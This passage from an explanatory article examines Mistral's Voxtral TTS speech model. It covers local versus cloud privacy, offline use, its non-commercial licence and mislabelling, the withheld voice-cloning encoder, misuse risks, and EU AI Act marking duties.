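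Encryption does less for privacy than the other two. ElevenLabs says its connections have "end-to-end encryption", which protects the text from eavesdroppers in transit. But ElevenLabs is itself one of the ends, because its model needs the unencrypted text to generate speech.

The reply is convincing for a large company with lawyers and an enterprise plan, but weaker for an individual or a small developer, who can't get ElevenLabs' Zero Retention Mode and has little power to negotiate. Google's no-logging policy is available to them, but they have to trust Google to follow it, whereas local generation doesn't require them to trust a speech company.

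Kokoro, Pocket TTS and the phone's built-in offline voice would keep the clinic's message just as private as running Voxtral TTS on the phone. The clinic could also run Voxtral on its own server. The phone would then send the message back only to the clinic that wrote it.

### Speech without a connection

Local speech also works without a signal. If the message arrived before the patient went into a hospital basement, the phone could still read it out there. It could also do so during an outage at the speech company.

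A cloud app can partly make up for this by fetching the audio before the phone goes offline. But to have every message ready, it would have to send every message to the speech company, including those the patient never plays. Fetching audio in advance works better for news articles, which are public.

An assistant that generates speech on the phone still needs a connection to write new answers if its language model runs in the cloud. Offline, the phone can only read out text it already has, which is enough for a patient with a saved message.

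## How much control do the downloadable weights give?

Anyone who downloads Voxtral TTS can keep the same version indefinitely, change its settings and run it on any hardware that can hold it. But the licence rules out commercial use, and the downloadable version can't imitate a new voice, so a company that wants its own voice in a phone app still depends on Mistral. Private users have more freedom, and no provider can monitor or switch off their copy.

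### Keeping and changing a copy

The release consists of an 8-gigabyte file of weights, a folder of preset voices and a few small supporting files. Mistral deprecated the March model after seven months, and when it eventually shuts down the API version, customers will have to switch to a model that may read the same text differently. Anyone with a saved copy of the release can keep using the old voice. CrispASR also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random starting values, so a sentence can come out the same way each time.

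Saving a copy of the weights is safer than counting on downloading the same version later. The file history on Hugging Face shows that Mistral "super-squashed" the repository, which merges earlier versions into one and removes the old ones. The weights may never have changed, but outsiders can't use the history to check.

A local user can also change the number of flow-matching steps and the strength of guidance, and isn't affected by outages or price rises. But the user has to handle maintenance, since Mistral is unlikely to fix a mispronunciation in a deprecated model and an iOS update could break the software that runs it.

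Anyone with the weights can test the model as much as they like, but the weights don't reveal whose recordings Mistral trained on. According to the Hugging Face page for CrispASR's conversion, *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603 — GGUF*, Mistral's model card doesn't summarize the training content.

Voxtral is harder to fine-tune, or train further on new examples, than people might expect of a model with open weights. Red Hat's *Text to speech for any language* (2026) describes how its team fine-tuned Orpheus-3B, another downloadable speech model, for a new language on four GPUs. The team chose Orpheus because it generates audio tokens the way a chatbot generates text, so standard training tools work. Those tools would not cover Voxtral's flow-matching transformer. Training on new recordings also requires converting them into codes, and the public files lack the encoder that does this.

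A developer could avoid the problem by having the model generate several readings of a difficult name and training it to prefer the best one, since the codes for its own output already exist. Mistral used this method to reduce word errors. It might correct pronunciation, but it wouldn't add a new speaker. Hugging Face lists four fine-tuned versions of Voxtral TTS, but uploaders choose that label, so the list doesn't prove that anyone has trained the model on new recordings.

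Companies can pay for more. Mistral AI's product page for speech offers enterprise customers custom deployments and model training.

### What "non-commercial" allows

Mistral released the weights under CC BY-NC 4.0, a standard Creative Commons licence that lets people copy, adapt and share the model for non-commercial purposes if they credit Mistral. SPDX's copy of the licence, *Creative Commons Attribution Non Commercial 4.0 International*, defines non-commercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation".

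According to Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation*, whether a use is non-commercial depends on its purpose, not on who the user is. A company can therefore make non-commercial use of the model, and a charity can break the licence by using it commercially. The table applies the definition to some likely cases. No court has ruled on them, and the middle ones are open to argument.

| Use | Allowed by the public licence? |
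|---|---|
| Having a phone read out its owner's messages | Yes |
| Testing the model at a university and publishing the results | Almost certainly |
| Giving away a reading app with no advertising | Probably |
| Trying the model at work before deciding whether to buy a licence | Unclear |
| Offering a free app with advertising | No |
| Selling an app or running a customer service line | No |

The licence is irrevocable. Mistral could remove the files from Hugging Face, but people who already have them could keep using them under the same terms.

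Even a volunteer's free app must credit Mistral, link to the licence and say whether the developer modified the model. The licence also forbids technical locks that stop recipients from using the weights in ways it allows. Apple encrypts apps on the App Store, so it is safer for the app to download the weights after installation as an unlocked file.

### Why it is not open source

Voxtral TTS isn't open source, because its CC BY-NC licence forbids commercial use, which an open-source licence must permit. Creative Commons itself says that its non-commercial licences don't qualify as "open" under the Open Definition, a widely used standard. Pierre Stock of Mistral nevertheless called the model "open source" in VentureBeat's *Mistral AI just released a text-to-speech model it says beats ElevenLabs*, and SiliconANGLE equated open weights with open source.

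Some people also mistakenly believe that Voxtral TTS has an Apache 2.0 licence, which would allow commercial use. As Slator points out, Mistral did use Apache 2.0 for the earlier Voxtral models. The mistake has also spread through a popular copy, TrevorJS's 4-bit version, which the model directory Mixpeek listed with the tag "apache-2.0" in June 2026. TrevorJS's software is named after one of Mistral's transcription models, so the tag may have come from that model.

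The wrong tag gives nobody extra rights, because CC BY-NC does not let recipients relicense the original. A developer who relied on the tag to sell an app would still need Mistral's permission. CrispASR's page lists the correct licence and says that the conversion grants no rights beyond Mistral's terms.

Software licences add to the confusion. The speech library any-tts is free for commercial use, but its documentation on Docs.rs warns that the models it runs have their own licences and identifies Voxtral as the restrictive one.

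### Where the restriction comes from

Mistral attributes the restriction to the preset voices. According to the model card, Mistral took these from datasets such as EARS, CML-TTS, IndicVoices-R and Arabic Natural Audio, and the voices are under CC BY-NC, so the model "inherits the same license."

This explains why nobody may sell the package as a whole. But Mistral could probably have released the weights under Apache 2.0 and the voices separately under CC BY-NC, unless the weights themselves depend on the restricted recordings, and the card doesn't indicate that they do. The restriction also protects Mistral's income, since businesses have to pay for the API or negotiate a licence to use Voxtral TTS commercially.

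Mistral's explanation has an awkward consequence for app makers. Creative Commons lets a licensor sell commercial rights, but only to material it controls. If other people own the rights to the preset voices, a commercial licence for the weights may not cover them. A company planning a phone app would therefore need to arrange

- a commercial licence from Mistral that covers copying the weights onto customers' phones,
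- a voice with commercial rights, either a preset that Mistral can clear or a new one made with Mistral's encoder,
- the speaker's consent, because CC BY-NC does not license publicity or privacy rights,
- a way to mark the speech as artificial if the app is offered in the EU.

### The missing encoder

Voxtral TTS can't imitate a new speaker without the codec's encoder, which Mistral left out of the download. According to vLLM's setup recipe, developers who supply a recording anyway get an error saying the encoder weights are "not available in the open-source checkpoint", although the checkpoint isn't open source.

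A local user therefore has to choose from 20 preset voices. TrevorJS lists five in English, one male and one female voice in each of seven other languages, and one male voice in Arabic. Mixing languages adds a little variety, since a French voice reading English text should produce English with a French accent.

The advertised voice cloning from a three-second sample works only through Mistral's service. Mistral's model card makes this unclear by listing "easy adaptation to new voices" as a feature, then directing readers to AI Studio for voice customisation. Slator reported that developers on Reddit and other forums complained that cloning was missing from the downloadable weights.

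Neither the model card nor the announcement gives a reason for leaving voice cloning out of the free weights. The likely motives are money and safety, but this is an inference. In Mistral's tests, Voxtral did best against ElevenLabs at cloning, so keeping that feature paid makes sense. VentureBeat describes the same strategy, in which free weights attract developers and Mistral earns money from its platform and customisation.

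But the licence already bars law-abiding businesses from using the download commercially, so leaving out the encoder mainly affects private users, who would bring in little money, and people who ignore licences, including fraudsters. That makes it more likely that safety, or at least Mistral's reputation, was part of the reason for the omission. The benefit to the public is smaller than it looks, because other downloadable models, such as Qwen3-TTS, can clone voices.

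Outsiders may also be able to replace the missing encoder. The decoder is public, so they could generate a large amount of audio from known codes and train a new encoder to recover the codes from that audio. This would take skill and computing time, and the voice imitation might be worse than with Mistral's encoder.

### What cloud customers can control

For most people, control over a voice means choosing who speaks, how names are pronounced and what mood the speech has. The cloud services generally offer more of this control than the downloadable weights.

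| Option | New voices | Pronunciation | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded Voxtral TTS | None | Respelling the text | Choice of preset |
| Voxtral TTS through Mistral | Cloning from a short sample | Respelling the text | Choice of sample |
| ElevenLabs | Cloning | Pronunciation dictionaries | Tags such as "[laughs]" in v4 |
| Google Cloud | Cloning for approved customers | Phonetic spellings for some voices | Plain-language instructions for Gemini voices |
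| Amazon Polly | Custom voices built by Amazon | Custom word lists | Mostly inferred from the text |

Voxtral's weak point is pronunciation. Mistral advises API customers to write numbers as words, hyphenate abbreviations (as in "F-B-I"), and remove emojis and formatting. A local app would have to do this clean-up itself. With Polly, a developer can list the correct pronunciation of a drug or street name once, and the service applies it every time.

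Cloud companies control cloning more tightly. When Google introduced Instant Custom Voice for its Chirp 3 model in 2025, customers had to apply for access and provide about ten seconds of speech, plus a recording of the speaker consenting to the synthetic voice. ElevenLabs also asks some users to prove that a voice is theirs. Amazon launched its custom service, Brand Voice, in 2020 with its own staff working alongside the customer, which makes anonymous cloning difficult.

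The clearest advantage of downloadable weights is that users can choose where to run the model. ElevenLabs doesn't release its weights, so a customer would have to negotiate to run them on its own hardware. Polly runs in Amazon's data centres. Google is a partial exception. In 2022 it introduced Speech On-Device, which transcribes and generates speech without a connection, and Toyota adopted it for cars. Speech On-Device predates Chirp 3 and the Gemini voices, so it doesn't show that those can run on a phone. Mistral's newest speech model can also run on a customer's own servers, by arrangement.

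### Misuse

Suppose a fraudster tries to use Mistral's API to generate a voice telling pensioners that their bank accounts are at risk. The API screens the text and rejects some requests with an error. If the audio is generated anyway and a victim reports the call, Mistral may be able to trace the account that generated it, close the account and delete any saved voice.

A local copy has none of these checks. Mistral's model card makes users responsible for obeying the law and prohibits uses that infringe other people's rights, but Mistral cannot see what they generate. An app developer could add a text filter, but a determined user could run the same weights in other software. Keeping a log to trace abuse would remove much of the privacy that local generation provides.

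The public files don't include the encoder, which limits the harm. A fraudster could use a preset voice to pose as a bank employee, but couldn't imitate a pensioner's son with those files alone.

Withdrawing a voice is also much harder. If someone whose voice was used for a preset objected to how it was being used, Mistral could delete the file from Hugging Face, but downloaded copies would remain. The model card showed 86,736 downloads in one month. Many were probably automated or repeated, but even a few thousand copies would be impossible to recall.

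### Who has to mark the speech as artificial

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires synthetic audio to carry a machine-readable mark that lets software detect it as artificial. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the start date as 2 August 2026. Systems on the EU market before then had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. That grace period has ended, so the rule now applies to them too.

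The duty to mark generated speech falls on the provider of the AI system. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that offers a generative app under its own name is the provider, whether the app is free or paid and whoever uses it. That definition doesn't depend on where the computing happens, so if a reading app runs Voxtral TTS on the phone, the company that sells the app has to mark the speech, not the phone's owner.

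Mistral is the provider of its own speech service, but its position differs when it only supplies the weights. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says general-purpose models on their own fall outside Article 50, although the Commission encourages makers of generative models to build in marking. Mistral's model card doesn't mention a watermark, so an app developer should assume the download has none.

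A cloud service may make this easier by marking its audio before the app receives it. According to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, an app maker may rely on marking from the model's supplier or a third party, but remains responsible for showing that it complies. A developer who uses the downloaded weights has to add the mark. A label in a file's metadata doesn't help when the phone plays speech straight from memory, so the obvious choice is an inaudible watermark in the sound itself. The app would add the watermark in a separate step after the decoder, and someone running the weights in other software could leave that step out.

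A consumer app would be taking a legal risk if it relied on Article 50's exemption for systems that don't substantially alter their input, even though a developer might argue that reading a message aloud doesn't change its meaning. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* says that the carve-outs in the guidelines aren't available to consumer-facing AI.

Fines for missing marks go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small businesses. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000.

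Other duties depend on what the app does. A conversational voice assistant must tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, while a button that reads out messages involves no two-way exchange. A business that uses a synthetic voice to pass as a real person must disclose this in a way listeners can perceive, so a hidden watermark isn't enough.

Someone who runs the model at home for personal use has no duties under Article 50. It is less clear whether a volunteer who gives away an app has any. The AI Act defines supplying a system to the market as doing so "in the course of a commercial activity", which may exclude a non-commercial project. But William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) transparency obligations* notes that open-source systems remain subject to Article 50, so releasing the code as open source does not by itself exempt the volunteer.
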